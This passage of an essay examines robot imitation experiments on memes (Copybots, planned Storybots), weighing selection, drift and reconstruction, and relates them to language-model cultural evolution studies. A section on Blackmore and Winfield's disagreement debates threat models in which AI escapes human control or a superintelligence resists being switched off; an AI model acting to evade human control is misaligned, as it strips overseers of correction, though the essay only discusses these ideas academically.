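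Choosing stories by their teller is less likely to produce a surprising result. Winfield and Blackmore write that an "elder" storyteller might emerge if new robots joined the group at different times. But a rule that favours the robot whose stories have been retold most turns a small early lead into a large one, so some robot is almost bound to become prominent. It would be more interesting to find out whether that robot is usually one of the first to arrive. Each robot would also have to guess whose stories were the most popular, because it hears only some of the group's conversations.

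### The narrative self and the selfplex

Winfield and Blackmore suggest that a robot with such a memory could develop a "narrative self" that would soon be unique to it. Researchers could then explore how each robot's self relates to the stories the group shares. Winfield had this aim as early as 2012, when he wrote that our remembered life story gives us the feeling, or perhaps the illusion, of being the same person over time.

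In 2003 Blackmore had also predicted that robots would acquire an illusory self, but for a different reason. She argued that children first use "I" to pick out one body from others and soon use it for an owner of beliefs, wishes and possessions. In her view, saying "I believe x" is more likely to get x repeated than just saying x, so memes spread better when they are attached to "I". She calls the growing bundle of memes the selfplex. She expected robots that imitated one another to invent a word for "I" and go through the same process, until they took themselves to be conscious.

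Winfield's narrative self grows out of what has happened to a robot, so even a solitary robot with a diary could have one, whereas a selfplex needs a community in which memes compete. The 2021 paper does not mention the selfplex, and its Storybots could not test Blackmore's prediction, because the programmer gives them the word "I". The word also would not help a story spread if robots chose stories at random. A proper test would leave the word out and let the robots coin words, as Steels's robots did, to see whether they invented one for "I".

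The claim about a narrative self needs a stricter test too. Any two robots with different histories will have different memories, and that alone hardly amounts to a self. The evidence would be stronger if a robot's past influenced which new stories it kept, so that robots that heard the same stories still became more different from each other.

### Were Storybots built?

The 2021 paper describes the storytelling experiments as "in preparation" and reports no results from them. In the abstract, Blackmore and Winfield ask readers to suggest hypotheses to test.

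Winfield (2017) called storytelling "a current project" in July of that year, and the 2018 paper presented it as a thought experiment. In March 2022, Winfield told Nautilus that there would have been some results if the pandemic had not closed the laboratory for most of a year or more. The closure explains only part of the delay, because the project was already under way more than two years before the pandemic. *Towards robots with common sense* (Winfield, 2024) still described storytelling as current work.

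Searches of the web, preprints and PubMed up to late 2026 found no Storybot trial by Winfield or anyone else. The closest work is *Robot narratives* (Sanz Orell, Bown and colleagues, 2021), which Winfield also worked on. It proposes an architecture for adding narrative to a robot's thinking, and a scenario for testing it with a mix of physical and simulated robots.

Other people have built robots that tell stories in a different way. Robophilosophy's *Euclid and Moira Tell Stories* (2026) announced a live conversation between two humanoid robots at a London science festival on 10 October 2026. Their makers, Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, use generative AI and hoped the pair might drift into a shared fantasy world. The announcement doesn't mention the two things that would make this a Storybot experiment: an internal simulator that checks what the other robot says, and a plan to follow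 a story through repeated retellings.

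## Do these robots show memes evolving in machines?

Once a run had started, nobody told the Copybots what to copy or perform, but some movements still left many more descendants than others. Winfield and Blackmore conclude that the robots had inheritance, variation and selection, the three ingredients of Darwinian evolution.

At a meeting in August 2007, Blackmore called the robots "true teme machines", saying that they operated outside human control and had all three ingredients. Winfield stressed at the same meeting that selection happened by necessity, without anyone programming it in.

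### The third replicator

In Blackmore's scheme, genes are the first replicator, memes are the second, and information that machines copy, vary and select would be the third. In *Tremes*, she dates the proposal to her 2008 TED lecture. She first called the new replicators temes, but had so much trouble with the word that she changed it to tremes.

Blackmore bases her argument on an analogy with the origin of memes. In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) argues that one replicator can build on the products of another. Genes built bodies, including those of an early human ancestor that began to copy gestures, sounds and skills. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, Blackmore (2014) suggests that the products of memes, such as computers, could start copying a new kind of information. This evolution would be faster than any before it and would demand enormous resources. People might end up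 like mitochondria, the former bacteria that now supply energy to the cells that absorbed them.

Blackmore has changed her mind about whether machines already copy, vary and select information without human intervention. In October 2014 she wrote that she did not know whether this was happening, and that if it was, we would not know about it. This is odd, because seven years earlier she had named an example, and its makers were recording every step. In her 2018 talk, *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI*, she believed that the process was under way, but labelled the emergence of tremes as speculation. Nguyen-Robertson, in *Memes and Tremes*, reports the talk more boldly, as saying that independent copying, variation and selection by machines were "now a reality". By 2021, when she wrote up the Memelab diary, Blackmore had decided that information counts as a third replicator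 only when human-made machines do all the copying, varying and selecting.

The Copybots meet this criterion if it is read literally. People supplied the robots' bodies, the copying program, the selection rule and the first triangles and squares, but that need not disqualify them. In Blackmore's theory, an earlier replicator always provides the machinery for the next, as genes built the brains that copy memes.

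The Copybots are arguably a better example of memes evolving in machines than the examples in Nguyen-Robertson's report of the 2018 talk. One of those was the software that Amazon and Google use to choose advertisements, but people write many of the advertisements, and people's clicks help determine which ones survive. Another was a group of Facebook programs that developed their own language, but programs that adapt to each other are not yet a population in which variants compete to be copied.

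However, the Copybots' memes cannot evolve together with the machinery that copies them, as Blackmore expects replicators to do. This coevolution makes a third replicator important in her theory. She argues that successful memes favoured genes for brains that were good at copying them, and later led people to develop writing, printing and the internet. No dance could improve a Copybot's camera or cause anyone to build another Copybot. The team's original plan, to breed successful memes into the robots' controllers, would have allowed some coevolution.

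### Did anything select the movements?

Under Blackmore's equal-odds rule, a robot is equally likely to choose any dance in its memory. Winfield explained in an interview with Nautilus how selection still happens. If five of the ten dances in a robot's memory are similar, the robot is more likely to choose that kind of dance than any other, so that kind becomes dominant.

But being common does not, on average, make a dance more common. If n of the M movements in memory are of one kind, the chance of performing that kind is n/M. With perfect copying and unlimited memory, its expected share after one more copy is

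(n + n/M) ÷ (M + 1) = n/M

which is the share it started with. Five dances in ten have an even chance of being next, and their expected share remains one half.

The actual share will rise and fall by chance, which biologists call random drift. Drift is strong in small populations, and four robots with five memories each hold only 20 movements. Even if every movement were equally easy to copy, some lines of descent would die out by chance, and eventually all 20 movements would descend from a single ancestor. In one 2015 run, descendants of a V-shape filled 12 of the 20 places, which could have happened by chance.

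Some movements could become more common than others because they survive copying better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robots remember ten V-shapes and ten squares, and that 95 per cent of V-shape copies but only 70 per cent of square copies are recognisable. If the robots chose both shapes equally often, their next 20 copies would include on average 9.5 V-shapes, 7 squares and 3.5 movements of some other shape. V-shapes would become more common relative to squares even though no robot prefers them.

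Whether this is selection depends on how we count the botched squares. If they are failures to reproduce, the V-shape has a selective advantage. If they are offspring that differ from their parents, the V-shape and the square had equally many offspring, and the change occurred in transmission. An equation published by the population geneticist George Price in 1970 separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w Δz) ÷ w̄

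Here z is a feature of a movement, such as its number of turns, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference between the original and its copies. A bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and the second measures change during copying.

For the Copybots, w does not depend on z. A demonstrator chooses a movement without regard to its shape, and Erbas and colleagues programmed observers to commit to a demonstrator when they saw its lights, before the movement began. The first term should therefore average about zero over many runs, and its fluctuations within a run are drift. Any consistent trend must come from the second term. By this accounting, the robots have inheritance and variation, but no selection in the strict sense.

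### Copying or reconstruction?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber would expect to find most cultural change in the second term. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that a copy must resemble its original and that the information that makes it similar must come from the original. Someone who copies a meaningless scribble has to get the shape from the page, but someone who sees a wobbly five-pointed star recognises it and draws a proper star, mostly from prior knowledge. Culture can remain stable, or converge on certain forms, because learners reconstruct things in similar ways.

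The Copybots reconstruct much of what they copy, since an observing robot fits whatever it sees to a path of straight runs and turns on the spot. Winfield and Erbas limited the trial with a square and an L-shape to right angles, so the program could also round a slightly wrong turn back to 90 degrees. Much of the fidelity in that trial therefore came from what the robots already had in common.

Dawkins draws the opposite lesson from this kind of correction. At Memelab in 2012, he discussed folding an origami boat, which he regards as self-normalising because a learner who follows the instructions does not repeat a teacher's slightly crooked fold. He thinks this makes memes more like genes, since small errors do not build up. The right-angled robots fit both descriptions. Their program supplied the exact angles, but they still copied the overall shape, a square or an L, from the demonstrator.

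Three experiments could help to separate selection, drift and reconstruction:

- **Single-file chains.** Each robot copies the one before it, and there is no choice between movements. Without competition, any consistent trend must come from the copying process.
- **Contests.** The robots start with equal numbers of V-shapes and squares, and the experiment is repeated many times. Under drift alone, each shape should take over in about half the runs. If V-shapes win much more often, ease of copying matters.
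- **Comparing the endings.** Many groups start with the same movements. If they end with similar shapes, reconstruction is probably pulling them there. If the winning shapes differ and are no easier to copy than the losers, drift is the simpler explanation.

The 2015 runs in which robots remembered only the latest movement come close to the first experiment. Most ended with a very simple movement, which suggests that copying strips out detail. The 20 runs with more memory could help with the third, but Erbas and colleagues show the evolved shapes from only two of them. Those runs also started from the same triangle and square, so lasting differences between them would meet the project's definition of artificial traditions.

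On present evidence, reconstruction and drift explain the results at least as well as selection does. The experiments are therefore less Darwinian than the 2021 paper implies, but they still show cultural change with inheritance.

### What did not evolve

None of the Copybots' dance movements was useful to them, so a movement could only become better at being copied. For Blackmore this is an interesting case, because she thinks memes can spread without helping anyone. In *The meme's eye view*, she argues that the beneficiaries of evolution are the replicators. The V-shape illustrates this unusually clearly, since neither the robots nor their makers gained anything from it.

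But human culture also accumulates improvements, and the robots' dances did not. In the same chapter, Blackmore says she defines memes strictly because she suspects that only imitation can keep a behaviour intact over several rounds of copying, let variants compete and allow changes to build up. The robots' figure of eight from 2011 survived several rounds, but the evidence that variants competed is weaker.

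Her chapter also suggests a reason. She argues that copying errors mostly destroy the "good tricks" a meme has acquired, so combining parts of different memes should be a better source of new ones. A Copybot stores each movement whole and never joins part of a triangle to part of a square, so its memes vary only through copying errors.

The 2014 navigation experiment did include selection by usefulness, because its robots favoured copied fragments that seemed to help them reach a target. But the researchers did not follow the fragments through long chains of copying. An experiment with both selection by usefulness and long chains could test whether useful movements improve as they spread. Winfield and Blackmore mention "cultural ratcheting", the usual name for cumulative improvement, only as something that might emerge among Storybots.

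### What the robots can do for memetics

Robert Aunger, who edited the book in which Blackmore's chapter appeared, challenged supporters of memes to prove that memes exist or to make supported predictions that other theories do not. Blackmore replied that no proof is needed, because people do imitate each other and memes are what they pass on when they do.

This is a fair answer, but it makes the existence of memes a matter of definition. Winfield and Erbas likewise defined a robot meme as a package of behaviour copied by imitation. By that definition, the first copied triangle was a meme whatever happened to it afterwards, so the experiments were certain to find memes.

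In the Nautilus interview, Winfield raised another common objection, that memes have no obvious counterpart to the code in DNA, but he didn't pursue it. A Copybot does have a code of sorts, the list of turns and distances in its memory. But a robot watching another sees only its movements, so it inherits any error the demonstrator makes in carrying out its instructions. In animals, by contrast, an injury to the body does not alter the genes that offspring receive.

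The demand for distinctive predictions is harder to meet. At Memelab in 2019, Blackmore asked whether memetics differed from the mainstream study of cultural evolution, and said that if it didn't she "might as well give up on memetics". She decided that it did, because memetics treats memes as replicators in their own right. Her favourite evidence is research on witch persecutions by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry, who concluded that these practices had benefited nothing but themselves.

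The Copybots do not help to decide between the two approaches, because memeticists and mainstream researchers would expect the same results. A memeticist would say that easily copied dances are successful replicators, while a mainstream researcher would say that the robots' way of learning favours some dances. When the Memelab group voted in 2023 on how optimistic they were about the future of memetics, Winfield gave the lowest score, 4, and Blackmore one of the two highest, 8.

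### Where Blackmore and Winfield disagree

The 2021 paper makes no claim about tremes or the risks of AI. Blackmore and Winfield's disagreement on these subjects appears in the Memelab diary, mostly in Blackmore's words. After a long walk with Winfield in April 2015, she wrote that he thought people feared the wrong things about AI, things that were exceedingly unlikely. He did not share her concern that the power of tremes undermines any idea that humans can control AI's future evolution.

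Winfield gave his own view of the risk from superintelligence in a 2014 Observer article, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*. He argued that for superintelligence to become a serious problem, people would first have to build an AI equal to a human. That AI would have to understand how it worked, succeed in improving itself, and then start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. He considered this improbable but not impossible.

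That argument does not address Blackmore's main worry, which does not depend on a single superintelligent machine. In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) claims that evolution is shaping our networks of phones, computers and servers, whatever their designers intend. She thinks people will give up their independence because they want what the machines offer, so they would not want to switch the machines off even though they could.

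Her argument has a weak point too, because selection need not favour what is good for the replicator at people's expense if people do the selecting. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders can favour docility, and argue that selfish traits need not result. They agree that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous. The objection therefore depends on how much of the selecting people still do, and the Copybots provide no evidence about that. Machines did all the choosing in their arena, but the experimenters could end a run whenever they liked.

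In 2023 Blackmore said that replicators are agents, and Winfield disagreed. The roboticist Owen Holland suggested that they have the "appearance of agency". A definition in Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known?* (2017) fits Blackmore's view. It describes a replicator as information that affects its surroundings "so as to make new copies of itself".

Applying this to the Copybots makes "agent" a very weak term. The V-shape's simple outline affected how well robots copied it, but a list of angles and distances has no goals and makes no choices. Winfield seems right about that. But this doesn't settle the question of control, because a flu virus has no goals either and is still hard to contain.

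### From imitating robots to language models

Blackmore gave a reason not to extend the robot results very far. In 2003 she called imitation an extremely crude way to copy information and expected digital copying to replace it in most machines. A robot could download a skill instead of watching another robot perform it. She thought the copying machinery would evolve along with the information until it replicated itself, and that we were "not likely to have control over this process."

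If machines copy files perfectly, they lose the source of variation that the Bristol team relied on. Language models can also copy text exactly, but they reintroduce variation when they rewrite it, because they usually change the words and can combine ideas from many sources. Blackmore had imagined something similar in *The meme's eye view*, speculating that programs posing as people in chat rooms might evolve by selectively copying one another and human users.

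Blackmore now applies her theory directly to AI. At Memelab in July 2023 she argued that AI is evolving for its own sake, not ours, and New Scientist summarised her September article, *The New Evolution*, in much the same terms. But Holland said in the Memelab discussion that language models are curated and do not learn, which suggests that people still do much of the selecting. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies* describes a related view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues hold that the models are cultural and social technologies, not autonomous agents. If so, the models might be a powerful new medium for human memes, as printing was, without hosting a third replicator.

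At the same meeting, Winfield contrasted language models with his robots that have a consequence engine and can ask "what if" questions. He said the language models were not creative and could not have "aha" moments. His remark concerned the creativity of 2023 models and does not bear on whether text evolves as models pass it around.

Two experiments published in 2025 do bear on that. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language-model agents into groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents independently picked a name from a shared list, then saw each other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on shared names without central direction, and some names won more often than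 chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference. Small groups of agents that stuck to an alternative could make the whole population switch.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Perez, Kovač, Léger and colleagues passed texts along single-file chains of language models. Each model was told to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it or continue it, and its version went to the next model. The texts tended to drift towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The pull towards these levels was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

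| | Copybots with equal odds | Naming game | Telephone game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between machines | Movements | Names from a fixed list | Texts |
| Source of variation | Errors in seeing and moving | Agents' differing choices, but no new names | Rewriting by the model |
| What favours some variants | Luck and ease of copying | Points for matching | The model's tendencies when rewriting |
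| Competition between variants | Yes, for places in memory | Yes | No, each text has one successor |

Agents in the naming game have the preference that the Copybots lacked. They do better by choosing a popular name, so an early lead tends to grow, which does not happen under equal odds. But the researchers supplied both that incentive and the list of names, and no new name could arise. The telephone game produces new material but has no competition, so its trends are what Sperber's theory would predict, with models in place of human learners.

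A stronger test of Blackmore's claim about tremes would combine the two designs. Agents would write their own texts and choose which of the texts they received to keep and pass on, and the experimenters would not reward them for either. If some texts consistently spread better than others across many groups because of the agents' choices, machines would be selecting the texts as well as copying and varying them.
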